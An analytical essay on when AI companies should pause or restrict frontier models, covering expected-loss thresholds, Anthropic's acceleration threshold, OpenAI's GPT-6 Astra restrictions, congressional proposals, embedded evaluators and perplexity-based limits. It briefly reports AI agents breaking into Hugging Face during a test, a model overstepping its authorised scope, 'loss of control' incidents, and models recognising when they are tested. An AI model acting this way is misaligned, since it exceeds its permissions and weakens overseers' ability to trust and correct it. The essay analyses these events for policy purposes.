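The rule counts only the loss that waiting would prevent. If six more weeks of safety work would remove half of the danger, the loss averted falls from 20 times the loss caused by waiting to 10 times, and the threshold rises to 10%. If a competitor would release an equally dangerous model during the delay, waiting might avert almost nothing. Delaying a release also doesn't prevent harm from models that are dangerous while still inside the company, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test. Decisions about training and internal use therefore need their own estimates of harm.

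People who apply the rule to the same evidence can still disagree because they would bear different losses. A company bears most of the loss from waiting, but most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on others. If the company would bear only a tenth of that damage, its threshold for waiting is 50% when the public's is 5%.

The rule helps little when the possible loss is extreme. Someone who considers human extinction a million times worse than a delay should wait whenever the probability of extinction is above one in a million, and hardly any evidence about a particular model could bring it below that. The argument then has to be about how long to wait and what waiting would achieve.

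The rule also treats the decision as final, but a company can wait six weeks, learn something and decide again. The option to revisit the decision makes short delays more attractive than the rule suggests.

### The cost of false alarms

If companies act on a 5% chance of harm, most of their pauses will prove unnecessary. Suppose 2 models in every 100 would do serious harm, and warnings from staff and testers lead to an alarm for 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. Managers would then pause about 12 releases in every 100, fewer than 2 of them for dangerous models. If each pause costs 1 unit and each harmful release causes a loss of 20, the pauses cost 11.6 units and avert a loss of 36, for a net benefit of about 24.

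But after enough false alarms, managers may stop listening. If they ignored two alarms in three, the net benefit would fall from about 24 to 8. A stricter alarm might catch only 70% of the dangerous models but go off for only 2% of the harmless ones. It would produce a net benefit of about 24 with only three or four pauses, so it would be better wherever false alarms damage trust.

Another answer is to choose a less costly response. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that slowing AI development would do more good than harm, so they favour measures that cost little, or have clear benefits, even if the danger proves unlikely. For costlier steps, they want thresholds set in advance, beyond which companies would have reason to move resources away from the riskiest research. If a delay is justified once the probability of the danger reaches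 5%, a measure that costs a tenth as much and averts the same loss is justified at 0.5%. An unverified report can therefore justify extra tests or tighter security without justifying a halt in training.

There are also options between releasing a model and keeping it internal. Business Today reports that one under consideration is to offer the most advanced systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

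### Anthropic's thresholds for automated research

In March 2025 Anthropic named two AI research capabilities that would require stronger security before it rolled out a model. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* describes them as the ability to fully automate an entry-level Anthropic researcher's job and the ability to speed up AI development too much.

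Anthropic has used staff surveys in its system cards, the technical documents published with its models, to help judge whether a model could replace a junior researcher. Its February 2026 Risk Report used a survey of 16 people for a similar purpose. METR pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI would substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

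That second objection would apply even to a perfect survey. Every respondent could honestly say that an AI that does 80% of a junior researcher's work can't replace the researcher, yet that AI could still greatly speed up the research. METR's November assessment described roughly this situation. The pace had roughly doubled, but people still made the most important contributions to training.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. The company therefore relied less on measurement and more on judgement.

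Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the acceleration threshold is now the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August it said it had not reached the threshold.

Ajeya Cotra's view that Anthropic has since crossed the threshold was her own interpretation of her METR colleagues' report and the company's policy. The measurements alone don't settle whether it has. Treating the interval around METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 as a probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is 2 or more. The chance is lower if only progress caused by AI counts, since METR attributed about a fifth of the acceleration to other causes.

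According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said on the day METR published that Anthropic's own report, due in the following weeks, would cover where the company stood in relation to its policy.

If safeguards matter as much as the policy implies, Anthropic should introduce them before its best estimate passes the threshold of 2. If crossing the threshold without them would be 20 times as bad as introducing them early, for example, Anthropic should act once there is a 5% chance that it has crossed. In August its private estimate was just below 2 and it thought a higher figure plausible, so the chance was probably already well above 5%.

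Anthropic has since taken some of these steps. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company moved pretraining of its next advanced model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment (how well it behaves as intended). Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow. Dario Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay. This suggests that managers judged the existing safeguards inadequate for the next model, though it doesn't show that they think the threshold has been crossed.

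The company also plans to try waiting 14 days after training an advanced model before using it in research on later ones. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic finished training its three unreleased models one to two months apart, so the longer wait would often end after the next model was ready. If a generation takes 45 days and depends entirely on help from the previous one, a 14-day wait would extend it to 59 days, and the legal minimum would extend it to between 105 and 135. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models.

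Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks even Amodei's proposal lets AI progress too fast. He told TechCrunch that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A wait of 60 to 90 days could slow the cycle considerably, but Yoon is right that it wouldn't limit how much each generation improves.

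### OpenAI's decisions about Astra

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra because of a risk it had not yet confirmed. In August 2026, Reuters reported that the company said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached the critical level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. On 1 September it formally classified the model as critical, and two days later it began a limited release. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

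A forecaster shouldn't treat "cannot rule out" as a measurement. Suppose a cautious company would say this 95% of the time if its model had reached the capability level, and 40% of the time if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is about 2.4, enough to raise a forecaster's probability that the model has reached the level from 30% to about 50%. The same statement could fully justify the precautions, because a company that takes them at a 5% probability should restrict a model long before it is sure.

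Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Someone still had to judge what rate of overstepping was too high. A model that oversteps once in 1,000 tasks would do so 1,000 times a day if people gave it a million tasks a day, and whether that is tolerable depends on what it does when it oversteps.

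OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but that alone doesn't show that the problem had gone away. OpenAI might have fixed the model, added controls around it, or accepted more risk because waiting had become too expensive. Running the same tests on both models without the added controls would help distinguish these explanations, because only a fix to the model itself should reduce the failures.

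thezvi found the new model more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI trained it to be more cautious, since training often improves some abilities at the expense of others.

Staff opinion is harder to trace in these decisions than in Anthropic's. The Axios report on worried employees appeared after GPT-6.2 came out, so it can't have influenced that release, though managers may have heard the same worries internally.

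### What lawmakers asked for

Representative Greg Casar responded to the Axios report by calling on Democrats to prioritize oversight of AI companies. According to IBTimes UK, he wrote that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Senator Brian Schatz called delaying action until the following year indefensible.

A hearing would be a sensible response to an anonymous report. Named witnesses would risk more by exaggerating, and members of Congress could ask for details that Axios left out, such as how often the models failed and on which tests. The committee would also need to call employees who disagree with the report, or it would learn no more than Axios did about how common the alarm is.

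Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed going much further. Common Dreams reports that their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. The permanent ban wouldn't depend on evidence about any particular model, because the bill is based on the premise that the possible loss is too large to accept.

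Other lawmakers asked for proof of safety. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wrote in September that OpenAI should withdraw GPT-6 Astra from public use if it couldn't guarantee the model's safety. No company could meet that standard for a powerful model if "guarantee" means a zero chance of harm. Representative Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents. His request is narrower, and an outsider could test at least part of it.

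Representative Ro Khanna wanted Amodei to disclose his "P(doom)", the probability he gives to catastrophe. The number would be useful, but a decision to release or pause also depends on how much a delay would reduce that probability. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. thezvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out.

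Amodei's essay of 30 November proposed laws requiring companies to assess the risks of training and internal use as well as release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the authorities could block training or use if a model's capabilities passed set limits without matching safeguards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, agreed with much of this but said Anthropic's lobbyists had so far promoted only one bill, an industry draft. Common Dreams says the draft would let the government block dangerous models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Such a rule would rarely let officials act on a 5% risk.

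In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he thinks would be hard at the current level of concern. He sees signs of wider support for protecting whistleblowers and making companies report incidents to Congress. Both measures would give later decision-makers better evidence.

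State governments can act separately. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". This is one side's allegation in a lawsuit, but a court can examine a list of incidents more easily than a general impression that models are out of control.

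### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like that of its employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. With such evaluators in place, decision-makers could learn whether an alarming rumour was true without waiting for a leak. In thezvi's view, neither company has fully kept its promise. Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI by giving access to six METR employees in October.

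OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It had proposed a much broader survey and had also asked to investigate internal incidents.
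- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't publish results about models that remain internal.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. A second Transluce study planned for early 2027 would come closest, because it would include information on how test results influence release decisions.

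Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. If employees who aren't on an approved list contact Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that there are no standards yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

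Interviewing only staff on an approved list can make a reassuring verdict much less informative. Suppose that, if a serious problem exists, 5% of staff know about it and would mention it in an interview. Twenty interviews with randomly chosen staff would uncover it 64% of the time. If staff who would mention it are half as common on the approved list, 20 interviews from the list would uncover it only 40% of the time. A reader who gave a hidden problem a 30% chance should lower that to 13% if the random interviews reveal nothing, but only to about 21% if the interviews were from the list.

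Some of Apollo's other terms are better. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Readers will then know what to ask about, though not whether the information was false or merely embarrassing.

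### Common limits tied to perplexity

In the post that published OpenAI's perplexity figures, Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits in advance, committing not to cross certain levels of perplexity and other measures until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone, reported by Free Press Journal, is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He hopes the first limit would lead to a series of them. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that Altman supports the idea, but PYMNTS notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date.

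Perplexity has an advantage over Anthropic's acceleration threshold because the score is the same whether a person or a machine found the improvement, so nobody has to work out how much of a company's progress AI caused. It also has an advantage over limits on computing power. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi and writing in a personal capacity, argues that much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently, which a cap on total computing power would not restrict.

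A limit on perplexity would miss most progress made after pretraining. OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit set somewhat below GPT-4's score in 2023 might have allowed nearly everything the company achieved over the next three years, including its reasoning models.

Companies would also have a new reason to manipulate the score. At present they want it to be low, but a company close to a limit would want it to look higher. Suppose the minimum allowed score is 0.70 and a model scores 0.67. If the company switched to a tokenizer that cuts the same text into 5% fewer tokens, the score would become 0.67/0.95, or 0.705, and the model would appear to be within the limit. Measuring the error per character of a shared text would prevent this, but a company could still leave similar text out of its training data or move more of its effort to later stages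 of training.

The right limit is also unclear, because nobody can yet predict which abilities will appear at which scores. If companies chose 0.70 today, they wouldn't know whether the dangerous abilities start at 0.72 or 0.60. Somebody would also have to decide whether a new monitor was good enough to let companies continue, and those companies would have a strong interest in the decision.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether rivals, especially Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models, would accept a shared cap. A company that stopped at a limit while others continued would bear the drawbacks of waiting but prevent much less of the loss, so getting rivals to agree matters at least as much as choosing the measure.

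### Judgement or fixed measurements

Experts can consider things that no test covers, such as a run of strange incidents or a change of mood among safety staff. They can also notice when a measure has stopped working, as Anthropic did when its models reached the top of its tests. But a company can influence expert judgement by choosing whom to ask, how to word the question and what evidence to show. thezvi doubts that anybody could specify a risk report that a company such as Meta or xAI couldn't easily game. He adds that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 in addition to the policy it otherwise follows.

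A fixed measurement leaves a company less room for excuses once a model passes the limit, but only if the company doesn't move the limit. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company had not fully defined ASL-4 when it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025. Anthropic replied that it had revised the system in October 2024 and that its current policy did include capability thresholds for the fourth level. The detailed tests for warning signs that it had promised were still missing.

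Models can also make measurements less reliable. Pachocki expects them to become better at recognising when somebody is testing them, so good behaviour in a test may reveal less about behaviour elsewhere. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists and regulators can't reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, and that case-by-case approval could let companies continue dangerous development with official endorsement. Their argument counts against relying on expert panels as well as tests, and it supports stopping at a level that seems clearly safe. Stopping there would mean losing more of AI's benefits, which is one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a general pause. He also doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely.

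A company could use two methods to detect dangerous models and hold a model back if either gave a warning. Suppose each method catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly stops 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. Together they would catch 96% of the dangerous models but stop 19% of the harmless ones. If 2 models in 100 are dangerous, the second method is worth adding only when the loss from releasing a dangerous model is more than about 29 times the loss from delaying a release. If it is only 20 times as large, the company would do better to improve one method than to hold models back on a warning from either.
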